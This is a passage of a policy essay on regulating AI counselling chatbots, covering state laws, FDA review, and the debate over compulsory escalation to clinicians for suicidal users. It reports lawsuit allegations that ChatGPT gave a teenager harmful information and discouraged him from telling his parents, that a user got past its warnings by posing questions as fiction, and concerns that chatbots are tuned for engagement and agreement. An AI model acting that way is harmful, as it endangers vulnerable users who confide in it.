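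Even a company that seeks the protection may not need much clinical help, because the law does not define meaningful involvement. A psychologist who reviewed the chatbot's scripts for an afternoon might count. Involvement in development also happens before Ruth opens the app, so it could improve the chatbot's replies to her, but the psychologist would not know that she had written anything.

### Illinois and Nevada reserve therapy for professionals

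Illinois enacted its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (HB1806) in August 2025. The law reserves psychotherapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to leave clinical decisions to AI. They may use AI for administrative and some supplementary tasks with the patient's separate written consent, which the patient can withdraw at any time. The state department that licenses professionals can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

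Within treatment, this is stricter than anything in New York's companion law. An Illinois psychologist who let software decide how urgent Ruth's danger was would presumably break the law. XInsight's Routing agent, which selects the next kind of therapy, would raise a similar problem if the psychologist relied on its choice.

The Illinois law leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so if a psychologist and a psychiatrist used the same AI tool with the same patient, only the psychologist would face the law's penalties. It also makes no exception for tools the FDA has reviewed. Aldhalimi worries that clinicians will avoid even permitted uses, because they must judge for themselves whether a tool complies and few have training in how such tools work.

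Nevada's AB406, in force since July 2025, covers psychiatrists as well as other mental health clinicians. It also bars AI from performing the functions of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Unlike the Illinois rules for clinicians, it directly prohibits AI companies from offering tools that would deliver mental health care. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health enforces the prohibition on companies, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Licensing boards deal with clinicians who misuse AI.

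A therapy chatbot that is legal in Utah would therefore need changes before its maker could offer it in Nevada. The maker could leave Nevada, or it could remove the therapy and sell the rest as a companion. If it did the latter, Ruth might type the same sentence into a product with less clinical content. The prohibition protects her from mistaking software for treatment, which is one of its purposes, but it does not give her a clinician.

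A New York bill, the Oversight of Technology in Mental Health Care Act, would supplement the companion law with rules like those in Illinois. It was pending when Aldhalimi wrote in 2026.

| Law | Start | Main rule | Escalation for a suicidal user | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Disclosure and a safety protocol | Referral | $15,000 a day |
| Utah, HB452 | May 2025 | Disclosure, limits on data sales and advertising | None required; a safety protocol helps the company's defence | $2,500 per violation |
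| Illinois, HB1806 | Enacted August 2025 | Clinicians may not hand clinical decisions to AI | None specified | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, AB406 | July 2025 | AI may not provide mental health care | None specified | $15,000 per violation |
| New York, pending bill | Not enacted | Similar to Illinois | None specified | $50,000 per violation |

The escalation column is based on Aldhalimi's account of the laws. According to that account, no state in the table requires a live handover, clinician outreach or emergency contact.

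These state rules may not last. A December 2025 executive order directed the Department of Justice to create a task force that can challenge state laws that impede federal AI priorities. Colorado is already replacing its first general AI law with a weaker one after a court challenge. Aldhalimi thinks Utah, New York and Nevada could face the same pressure, particularly if the task force finds their safety protocols excessive. New York's referral duty is part of such a protocol. Rules about who may practise psychotherapy are probably safer, because states have traditionally controlled professional licensing and, in Aldhalimi's view, federal action cannot displace that authority.

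Aldhalimi would prefer federal minimum standards for consumer protection, medical devices and health data that states could add to. For now, medical device rules are the main federal rules that could apply to a therapy chatbot's clinical performance, and most products avoid them.

### How wellness products escape device rules

Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), evidence of that intention can include the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution.

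Mental health apps fall into three categories. The law does not count an app as a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app that helps people keep regular bedtimes would probably qualify for this exclusion. Some other apps do meet the definition of a device, but the FDA considers their risk low and chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. One of the FDA's examples is software that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition, for use when their anxiety rises. The FDA actively regulates the remaining devices, which would include a chatbot that claims to treat major depression.

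Most commercial mental health apps are consumer wellness products that the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised. MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, reported in September 2026 that the agency had loosened some restrictions on which digital tools count as exempt wellness products, but had not changed its rules for software that counts as a medical device.

Two speakers at an FDA meeting in November 2025 disagreed about whether the exemption is safe. Thomas Hull spoke for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Hull argued that such apps can remain low risk under existing policy, and said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must use it alongside professional care. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR,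 answered that wellness and mental health products overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

Zuckerman's objection is the stronger one for suicide risk. A user might download Ash because she argues with her sister, then tell it three weeks later that she wants to die. Reminding her at that point that the app is not a therapist would be accurate, but she would still have to find a therapist herself.

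Device law may even discourage a wellness company from moving from referral to clinician outreach, because doing so could bring more regulation. For the November meeting, the FDA counted products as digital mental health devices if they are meant for a psychiatric condition and increase a patient's access to mental health professionals. It also treated tools that contribute to a patient's assessment or monitoring as diagnostic. A chatbot that displays a helpline number probably doesn't fit these descriptions, but one that estimates how suicidal Ruth is and alerts a clinician might well fit them, and its maker could then have to seek authorisation.

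### Has the FDA authorised any such device?

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, all without AI, for conditions such as insomnia, depression and substance use disorders. Most of these require a prescription.

Ten months later, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised over 1,500 devices with an AI component, but still no generative-AI device in any field of medicine.

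*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, complicates that second statement. It points to an UpDoc product, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol inside the product determines what happens. Perhaps the FDA does not count this as a generative-AI device for that reason. UpDoc's software follows up with patients between visits and is not a therapy chatbot, but a hard constraint on escalation would need the same division between model and protocol.

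The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, has an AI voice agent that is already delivering cognitive behavioural therapy over the telephone with the FDA's permission. Patients can therefore receive AI therapy through the pilot before the agency has decided whether any such product is safe and effective.

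### The prescription device that FDA advisers discussed

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met by video on 6 November 2025 to advise the agency on generative AI for mental health. The agency gave members a hypothetical case in which a provider has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder. The patient is often tearful under growing stress and has always refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The provider can prescribe a chatbot that imitates a human therapist. It is intended for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy, and they would use it alone at home.

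FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members wanted the provider to examine the patient thoroughly, including for substance use or metabolic conditions that might explain the symptoms, before prescribing the chatbot. The patient and provider should also have a plan in case symptoms get worse. Developers could add a single-tap button that connects the patient to further support, such as emergency services. The prescriber should be able to see information about how the patient uses the device, and the label should carry crisis information.

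These safeguards would give Ruth more protection than New York's law does, because someone with clinical training would know that she was using the chatbot. But the button works only if she presses it. Whether the plan would lead to a call from the provider depends on what she and the provider wrote in it, and the provider may not read the usage data until the next appointment. The FDA had suggested alerts for thoughts of self-harm as a possible safeguard in its question, but the summary does not list automatic alerts among the measures that members agreed on. Brooke Trainum, an invited speaker, warned that people often ignore alerts when they come too frequently.

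The chatbot in this case is for people who have refused therapy, so a plan that sends them to a therapist in a crisis relies on help they have already turned down. Zuckerman said at the meeting that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. A plan might work better if it named someone the patient already accepts, such as the provider who prescribed the chatbot.

### Removing the clinician

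The agency then asked about selling the same product without a prescription. In the mildest version, anyone already diagnosed with major depression could buy it. In another, the chatbot would diagnose and treat depression by itself. In the last, it would do so for several conditions related to sadness, in people who had never seen a provider about them. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reported that panel members seemed shocked by the questions and were sometimes lost for words.

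The committee judged all three versions significantly riskier than the prescription device. For people with a diagnosis, members would consider sale without a prescription only in mild cases, with a reliable way to verify the diagnosis and clear routes to further care. For a chatbot that diagnoses people itself, they wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a mechanism that stops use or escalates care when the chatbot detects high risk or is uncertain. This mechanism is the closest the adult discussion came to compulsory escalation. It would work without any action by the patient, but the FDA's minutes do not specify to whom the patient should be referred.

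Members were stricter about people aged 21 and under. They supported continuous oversight by a clinician even for a prescribed chatbot, with data going back to clinicians and clear routes for escalation. They were very uncomfortable with any autonomous version for this group. They also worried that poorer young people might get a chatbot while others got a clinician, a concern that also applies to adults.

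Trials were the other main subject. According to the FDA's summary, members thought it might be important to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one that involves a human. They also wanted trials to measure false negatives, where a device misses a danger.

It would take a large trial to do both at once. Suppose that 5% of users have a suicidal crisis during the trial, that the version with human involvement misses 10% of those crises, and that the FDA would accept an autonomous version as long as it missed fewer than 20%. (All three figures are invented.) With *p* = 0.10 as the share missed by both versions if they are equally good, and *d* = 0.10 as the tolerated difference, the standard formula for the number of crises needed in each group is

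(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

This comes to about 141 users in crisis per group. The constants give an equally good device an 80% chance of passing, and a device at the limit a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Since one user in twenty has a crisis, each group needs about 2,800 users. A trial can detect an improvement in average depression scores with far fewer people. A chatbot could therefore plausibly be shown to relieve depression before anyone knew how often it missed a suicidal patient.

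The comparison is also difficult to run. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee how his team tested Therabot, a generative-AI therapy chatbot that produced strong improvements in symptoms in a randomised trial. A classifier flagged possible crises and offered ways to escalate, while people monitored all messages in near real time and intervened clinically when needed. This was a responsible way to run the trial, but it means the results don't show how users would fare without human reviewers.

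### Who counts as the human in the loop

Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, argued at the meeting that the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician whenever an AI product gives any healthcare support. In his company's app, a licensed counsellor intervenes when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. Of the speakers, Chick most directly proposed making a clinician compulsory, though his company sells the model he was recommending.

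A committee member, Dr Liran, asked how regulators could stop companies from meeting such a requirement with too few staff. Chick replied that rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and that those professionals should be accountable for failures.

A staffing rule would need to specify how many clinicians a service must have. To use invented figures again, if 100,000 people use a service each week and its detector flags 1% of them, clinicians would have 1,000 cases to review. At 20 minutes a case, that is about 333 hours of work a week, or roughly nine full-time clinicians, not counting cover for nights and holidays or follow-up calls. A law that required only "a licensed clinician" could leave one person to review every case, and putting that person's licence at risk would punish them for the company's failure to hire enough staff.

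Responsibility for harm was also unsettled. Jacobson thought developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that once the FDA had authorised an autonomous device, its maker could use the authorisation to defend itself against people the device had harmed.

### The two axes of the August 2026 paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind, to gather views on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency states on its page for the paper that the document is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it discusses.

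The paper rates the risk of a software function by how independently the function acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics lists four levels of independence. The examples in this table are invented to show where a counselling chatbot might fall.

| Step | What the chatbot does for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Gives her a score for her depressive symptoms |
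| Action-directing information | Tells her to go to an emergency department tonight |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Prepares an alert, which a clinician reads before telephoning her |
| Autonomous action | Contacts a crisis team itself |

Escalation therefore makes a function more independent. A chatbot that urges Ruth to get emergency care is more directive than one that only describes depression, and a chatbot that summons a crisis team by itself is at the top of the scale. Putting a clinician between the alert and the action moves the function down one level, so the framework would favour clinician outreach over automatic emergency contact, though it requires neither.

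On the other axis, a counselling chatbot would score high with almost any design, because a wrong judgment about suicide can be fatal. The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than functions for professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable, and Ruth, in despair at eleven at night, is an extreme case.

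The FDA recognises that a conversation can change category as it goes on. A chatbot may begin with general information about low mood and, twenty messages later, tell the user what to do. The agency would therefore look at whole, realistic conversations. According to Innolitics, it would also judge how directive advice is by its substance, so a company could not make advice less directive by adding a line about talking to a doctor.

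### Escalation as something to test

The paper proposes evaluating these devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, with standard tests of competence followed by checks in realistic settings. One of the ten proposed elements for testing is "safety-critical recognition and escalation". Testers would measure how long a device takes to escalate as a conversation develops, and whether it offers too much reassurance. If a user mentions tiredness in the third message, hopelessness in the twelfth and a suicide plan in the twentieth, a device that asks about suicide at the twelfth would presumably do better than one that waits for the plan.

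Testers would also count escalating too often as a failure. Arnold & Porter confirm that the agency sees safety concerns in both too much escalation and too little. This is stricter than the guide that Bentley and colleagues tested, which rated a false alarm as having low potential for harm. But an unnecessary trip to an emergency department takes up a night, may lead to a large bill, and may teach the user not to mention suicide again. A single score for "over-escalation" would be misleading if it counted that trip the same as an unneeded helpline number.

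Another proposed element covers systems that take actions over several steps, and includes human checkpoints before any irreversible action. Calling the police to Ruth's home seems to be irreversible. A person would therefore have to approve the escalation, which is different from requiring a person to receive it.

After these tests, a company would confirm the results with clinical evidence suited to the risk. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside ordinary care and its outputs do not affect patients. This works well for software that reads X-rays but is harder to justify for suicide risk. If the device flagged Ruth and her clinician had noticed nothing, the researchers would have a warning that their study design required them to withhold. They would need an exception for such cases, and each exception would change the care they were trying to observe.

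In its most contentious proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated testing and clinicians' review of sampled conversations. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this, partly because studies before sale can bankrupt a company and cover only one version of a model that will soon change. Innolitics earns its money from device makers, but its point about changing models is a good one. Abrams had already objected to this kind of approach in November 2025, warning that the agency too often approves first and evaluates problems later. His objection is especially strong for suicide risk, because monitoring finds a missed crisis only after a user has gone through it, and a sample of conversations may contain very few crises.

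### The comments, and what remains undecided

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, which gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks the agency to refine them. It asks that clinician oversight and practical feasibility be central to the design of the rules for authorised devices. It also insists that "device" should not include software outside the legal definition, which would keep the wellness exemption intact and leave the status of Ruth's wellness app unchanged.

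Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, an advocacy nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that AI companions and chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health purposes.

The discussion paper does not resolve this dispute. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained which generative-AI functions are devices, or how much evidence it would expect at each position on the two axes. It is also unclear how the axes relate to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices, which help determine what a company must prove before selling a product.

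Formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that. The agency lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its work for the current fiscal year. But device guidance would apply to products that claim to treat an illness. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people already turn to when distressed, are currently outside the agency's remit.

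## The case for making escalation to a clinician compulsory

Supporters of compulsory escalation want the law to require companies to put any counselling chatbot user who may be suicidal in touch with a clinician, either through a live handover or by having a clinician contact the user. Displaying a phone number would not be enough. The laws of New York, Utah, Illinois and Nevada contain no such requirement. The main professional bodies supply much of the reasoning for it, but they have not called for such a rule.

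### What professional bodies and experts ask for

The American Psychological Association accepts chatbots only as "a supportive adjunct, not substitute" to treatment by a qualified person. Its 2025 advisory calls their handling of crises "limited and unpredictable" and says that all apps must have rigorously tested escalation pathways for when they detect risk. At minimum, these pathways must include contact details for services run by people, such as the 988 crisis line, so an app could comply by showing the user the number and a working link, without involving a clinician. The advisory also lists AI's role in crisis care, and its "absolute limits", as questions for researchers.

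The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, wrote to three congressional caucuses on 22 April 2026, as Reynolds reported in Medical Economics. According to Henry, in *AI chatbots and mental health*, it wants all chatbots to identify suicidal ideation reliably and respond by immediately referring users to a hotline, recommending further medical care, or both. The AMA's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* also calls for chatbots to use de-escalating language and for adverse events to be reported. The AMA would also require chatbots to disclose whether a human oversees them, which would tell users little if oversight were already compulsory.

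Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die must be "connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". Her standard covers people with suicidal intent, not everyone with suicidal thoughts, and a trained but unlicensed crisis counsellor might meet it. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* rates ChatGPT and Gemini as helpful for referral but rejects chatbots for crisis intervention, since they do not consistently recognise crises and are not qualified to deal with them. Chase Chick's proposal to the FDA's advisers was stricter than Wilcox's because it required a licensed clinician.

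In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey of psychologists, 97% said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% said that they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. These answers concern possible harms, not how often they occur or whether a clinician should have to step in.

Glasner and colleagues cite one study of clinicians and one of people who use generative AI as evidence of a strong consensus that a human in the loop is important, desirable and appropriate. But someone can want human oversight in general without wanting a stranger to phone them after a bad night. A survey that explained what each of the four levels of escalation involves and asked users to choose between them would be much more useful.

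### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam confided in ChatGPT for months, and that it gave him harmful information and discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing in response.

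OpenAI called the death devastating but denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, that he had been suicidal for years before using it, and that he got around its warnings by pretending to write about a fictional character. It also says that, by his own account, people in his life had ignored his requests for help. Both sides describe repeated referrals but disagree about what else ChatGPT did and whether it contributed to his death.

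These are still the claims of two parties to a lawsuit. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others in February, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. In the latest reported step, also procedural, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original motion concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, but warns that the motion is a partisan document.

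More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. One of that month's private suits, announced by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), concerns a 15-year-old who died. But the number of lawsuits is poor evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths. More than a million people a week discuss suicidal plans or intent with ChatGPT, and some of them would die even if the chatbot had no effect.

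Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with NPR. Rottenberg's human therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her parents chose not to sue, and Reiley campaigns for the AI industry to change.

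The transcript is good evidence that Rottenberg told a chatbot what she hid from a clinician. Reiley also believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people, but a transcript cannot establish that. Rottenberg may have confided in Harry because she expected no one else to find out. If so, a rule that sent her words to a clinician could have kept her from telling Harry as well.

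In both cases the chatbot made referrals, and the person still died. Supporters of a compulsory rule reasonably take this as a sign that referral is not always enough. But the two cases cannot show how often referral works, because users who called a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion and survived do not appear in lawsuits or news reports.

### A death cannot be undone

The argument from irreversibility has three premises:

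1. Nobody can reverse a suicide, but people usually recover from a call they did not need.
2. Contact with a clinician prevents some suicides that referral would not.
3. When one kind of error is permanent and the other is recoverable, a service should accept many recoverable errors to avoid a permanent one.

Therefore a service should bring in a clinician whenever it finds signs of suicide risk, even if most of its alarms are false.

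The third premise is the intuitive part, and the second does most of the work. Let *d* be the share of flagged users who would die without a clinician's involvement, *e* the share of those deaths that escalation prevents, and *h* the share of flagged users who die because of escalation (after an unwanted call has taught them to stop confiding in anyone, for example). Escalation saves lives on balance only if

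*d* × *e* > *h*.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 of every 10,000 flagged users would otherwise die within a year, and that escalation prevents one of those deaths. At 20 minutes a case, escalating all 10,000 would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one clinician's work. Many people would consider that a good use of a clinician's time. But if escalation also caused one death per 10,000 flagged users, it would save no lives overall. The fact that death is irreversible matters equally for the deaths a policy prevents and the deaths it causes.

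Evidence that clinician outreach prevents no more suicide attempts than referral would undermine the second premise, as would evidence that users disclose less once they know a clinician may call. Low contact rates also weaken it, because a clinician cannot help someone who never answers. Glasner and colleagues reached fewer than half of the users their system flagged. Even if all three premises hold, they support a broad trigger more clearly than any particular level of escalation above referral. Nearly everyone can recover from a phone call, but some people may not recover from a police visit or a night in hospital.

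### Offering counselling brings counselling's duties

Supporters also argue from what the product does:

1. A professional who offers counselling must respond when a client is in danger.
2. The duty exists because the professional invites people to disclose their distress and to rely on the response.
3. Some chatbots issue the same invitation, and users rely on them in the same way.

Therefore the companies behind those chatbots owe their users a comparable duty, which includes having a trained clinician assess anyone who may be suicidal.

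The AMA wants a tool's function to determine its legal status, so that a company cannot avoid regulation by saying that its product has no medical purpose, according to a summary of STAT's reporting in *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*. The AMA also observed that a chatbot can move from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within one interaction, Healthcare Dive reports. Rottenberg's "Harry" illustrates how little a product's label matters, since she was using ChatGPT as a therapist although OpenAI did not sell it as one.

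It is harder to argue in law that anyone who counsels a suicidal person owes a clinician's duties, since the pastors in *Nally* did such counselling without owing them. Companies also contest such duties. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That case is closer to *Tarasoff* than to a suicide case, because the danger was to other people. Even if a company has no duty to warn strangers, it might still owe a duty to its own distressed user.

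The third premise can be tested. If most users treat a chatbot as a diary or a search engine and don't expect it to look after them, the comparison with counselling fails for that product. The available evidence suggests otherwise for some teenagers. The American Psychological Association cites a finding that 33% would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. The argument is strongest for products marketed as counselling and weakest for a general-purpose chatbot that receives one desperate message among unrelated requests.

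### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the company accepts a duty to respond. Supporters still have to explain why a licensed person must carry it out:

1. Somebody has to decide whether a suicidal user is safe for the night, and must be answerable for that decision.
2. Software cannot be answerable, because it has no licence to lose and cannot explain itself to a disciplinary board.
3. Keeping the user safe may require action outside the conversation, such as calling a relative or arranging an emergency evaluation.
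4. A licensed clinician can do both: answer for the decision and act on it.

Therefore the decision belongs to a licensed clinician.

If the allegations about Adam Raine's messages are true, software flagged them but nobody was responsible for acting on the flags, which is the failure that supporters of compulsory escalation would expect. Under a rule requiring a named clinician, that person would have received the flags and later had to explain what they did with them. The American Psychological Association likewise stresses that licensed providers have a code of ethics, specialised training and a state board that regulates them.

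The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim about action is mostly practical. In the protocol that Glasner and colleagues tested, one clinician tries to keep an acutely suicidal user on the telephone while a colleague calls the person the user named at enrolment. If necessary, they arrange transport to an emergency department or ask local services for a welfare check. Software could place some of these calls, but a dispatcher or the user's contact will have questions, and someone has to judge whether the answers call for a change of plan. However, trained crisis-line volunteers do much of this without a licence. If they kept users as safe as licensed clinicians did, the argument would support requiring a trained human, but not a licensed one.

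The claim about accountability has a different weakness, which is that a company can also answer for harm in court, as OpenAI may have to in the Raine case. Supporters can reply that a lawsuit comes after the death and takes years, while a clinician who fears losing her licence has a reason to act immediately. This is plausible, but only if the clinician has enough time for each case. If audits found reviewers closing alerts within seconds, or if the threat of damages made companies respond just as quickly without clinicians, the fear of losing a licence would add little.

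### Rules that give way under pressure

The last argument concerns the form of the rule, and explains why supporters want a hard constraint rather than a strong preference:

1. Some of the people in most danger will try to talk the chatbot out of escalating.
2. Companies gain from longer conversations and lower staffing costs, so they have reasons to weaken the rule.
3. A rule that gives weight to either pressure will fail most often where the danger or the cost is greatest.

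Therefore escalation must be a rule that neither users nor commercial goals can override.

An average success rate can hide this problem. Imagine 1,000 users at risk, of whom 100 insist that they are fine and ask the chatbot to drop the subject. A flexible rule escalates 99% of the users who do not object, but only 60% of those who do. It misses 9 people in the larger group and 40 in the smaller one. The company can truthfully report that the rule worked for 95% of users at risk, even though more than four-fifths of its failures were among the 100 who resisted. (These figures are invented.)

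OpenAI's defence in the Raine case gives the first premise some support, because the company says Adam got past the warnings by presenting his questions as fiction. On the second premise, the Raines allege that OpenAI removed safeguards to make ChatGPT more engaging. The allegation is unproven, but others have raised similar concerns. The American Psychological Association warns that developers often build these systems to maximise engagement and train them to agree with users, and Henry reports that the AMA wants no advertising or sponsorship to influence care-related guidance.

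A hard constraint removes only some of this pressure, because users can still avoid saying things that trigger a phone call, and companies can still raise the detector's threshold or hire too few clinicians. Users can also convince clinicians that they are fine.

The case for a hard constraint would weaken if a flexible system held up as well as fixed code when testers argued with it, begged it and lied to it. It would also weaken if most users who took back a worrying message were telling the truth, for example that they were writing a novel or making a dark joke. A rule that ignored retractions would then mostly produce unwanted calls.

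### No AI therapy without a licensed professional

Some people want more than a rule for emergencies and argue that AI should deliver therapy only if a licensed professional is in charge of the treatment from the start. The American Psychological Association comes close to this position when it advises against using chatbots in place of a qualified provider, and Illinois and Nevada have enacted versions of it.

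Henry describes a ban on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness, but the American Medical Association would exempt those that have had "appropriate regulatory review". A chatbot with FDA authorisation could presumably treat Ruth with no clinician involved.

Few legislators had adopted the stricter view by spring 2025. In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues reviewed bills introduced in all 50 states from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI in mental health. Of these, 49 required a human to monitor, approve or take part in an essential step, but only 6 explicitly required oversight by licensed mental health professionals. States had enacted 20 of the 143, a count that predates the Illinois law.

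The two rules would treat Ruth differently:

| Situation | Rule for emergencies only | Licensed professional in charge |
|---|---|---|
| She wants help with depression and has no clinician | She can use the chatbot | She cannot use it for therapy |
| She works through therapy exercises | The chatbot works alone | Her clinician chooses the treatment and follows it |
| She writes that she is thinking of killing herself | The service must bring in a clinician | Her own clinician decides what to do |
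| She hides her suicidal thoughts from the chatbot | Nothing happens | Her clinician has a chance to notice |

The stricter rule depends less on software detecting a crisis, because a clinician already knows the user. The safeguard is imperfect, since Rottenberg's therapist did not know either. The American Psychological Association recommends that clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use and that patients bring it up themselves. This might have helped Rottenberg if she had been willing to answer.

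Requiring a clinician to be in charge of therapy is the stricter rule, but it may allow more flexibility in an emergency than automatic escalation. The clinician could decide that a patient with long-standing passive suicidal ideation needs an appointment later that week rather than a call that night, whereas automatic escalation would require the call regardless. Someone could therefore support professional control of therapy and still oppose automatic escalation.

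The two rules also require different evidence. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 94% of psychologists agreed that chatbots cannot treat conditions with enough nuance. That supports professional control of ordinary treatment but has little bearing on what should happen in a crisis. If trials found that people with mild depression did as well with an unsupervised chatbot as with a supervised one, the case for the stricter rule would be considerably weaker. The case for the emergency rule would barely change unless the trials were large enough to count missed crises. The stricter rule also has a bigger drawback, because it would turn away people who cannot find or afford a clinician. Its supporters would need to show that those people are better off with no chatbot therapy at all.

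## The case for referral or graded responses instead

Some opponents of mandatory handover to a clinician want the chatbot to support the user, refer her to human help and let her decide whether to seek it. Others would let the chatbot handle milder cases alone but require it to bring in a person when the danger is acute.

### People with no other help

Much of the case for referral appears in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an essay by Miers and Yeh of the University of Akron's law school. They note that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Some are ashamed. Others work in fields such as aviation, where they can lose their certification if they get treatment, or feel that a crisis line is too much for a fleeting thought. For these people, the alternative to a chatbot is often telling no one. Miers and Yeh also cite a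 study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. That is about 3% at most, and the study had no comparison group to show what those 30 would otherwise have done.

A service that needs a clinician for every suicidal disclosure can enrol only as many users as its clinicians can cover. Supporters of a compulsory clinician reply that scarcity justifies a smaller service, not a lower standard, just as a clinic with two psychologists keeps a waiting list instead of having unqualified staff treat the extra patients. This is a good answer for a counselling website, which chooses whom to enrol. It works less well for ChatGPT, because someone may already be using it to fix their CV when they mention that they want to die, and OpenAI can't put them on a waiting list at that point.

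Lack of access also explains less of this chatbot use than the argument suggests. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide or wished to be dead in the past year. Yet 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15% had received no professional care that year. About 31% said they turned to AI because they could not afford professional help, and 29% because it was not available soon enough. The sample probably overstates access to care, since people could qualify for the survey by being in treatment. Still, many people who confide in chatbots already have a clinician, and a compulsory rule could send the alert to that clinician instead of a stranger.

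### Why people tell a chatbot

The most common reason in the survey, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so some were keeping their distress from people they did trust. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have had nobody to watch him if the participant had been admitted to hospital.

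Miers and Yeh argue that people speak candidly to chatbots because no human is there to judge them or feel burdened, and because providers generally do not call the police. Compulsory handover to a clinician would remove both assurances. Ruth might then say nothing, and the chatbot could not even give her a helpline number. The argument depends heavily on how many users would hold back, which is an empirical question.

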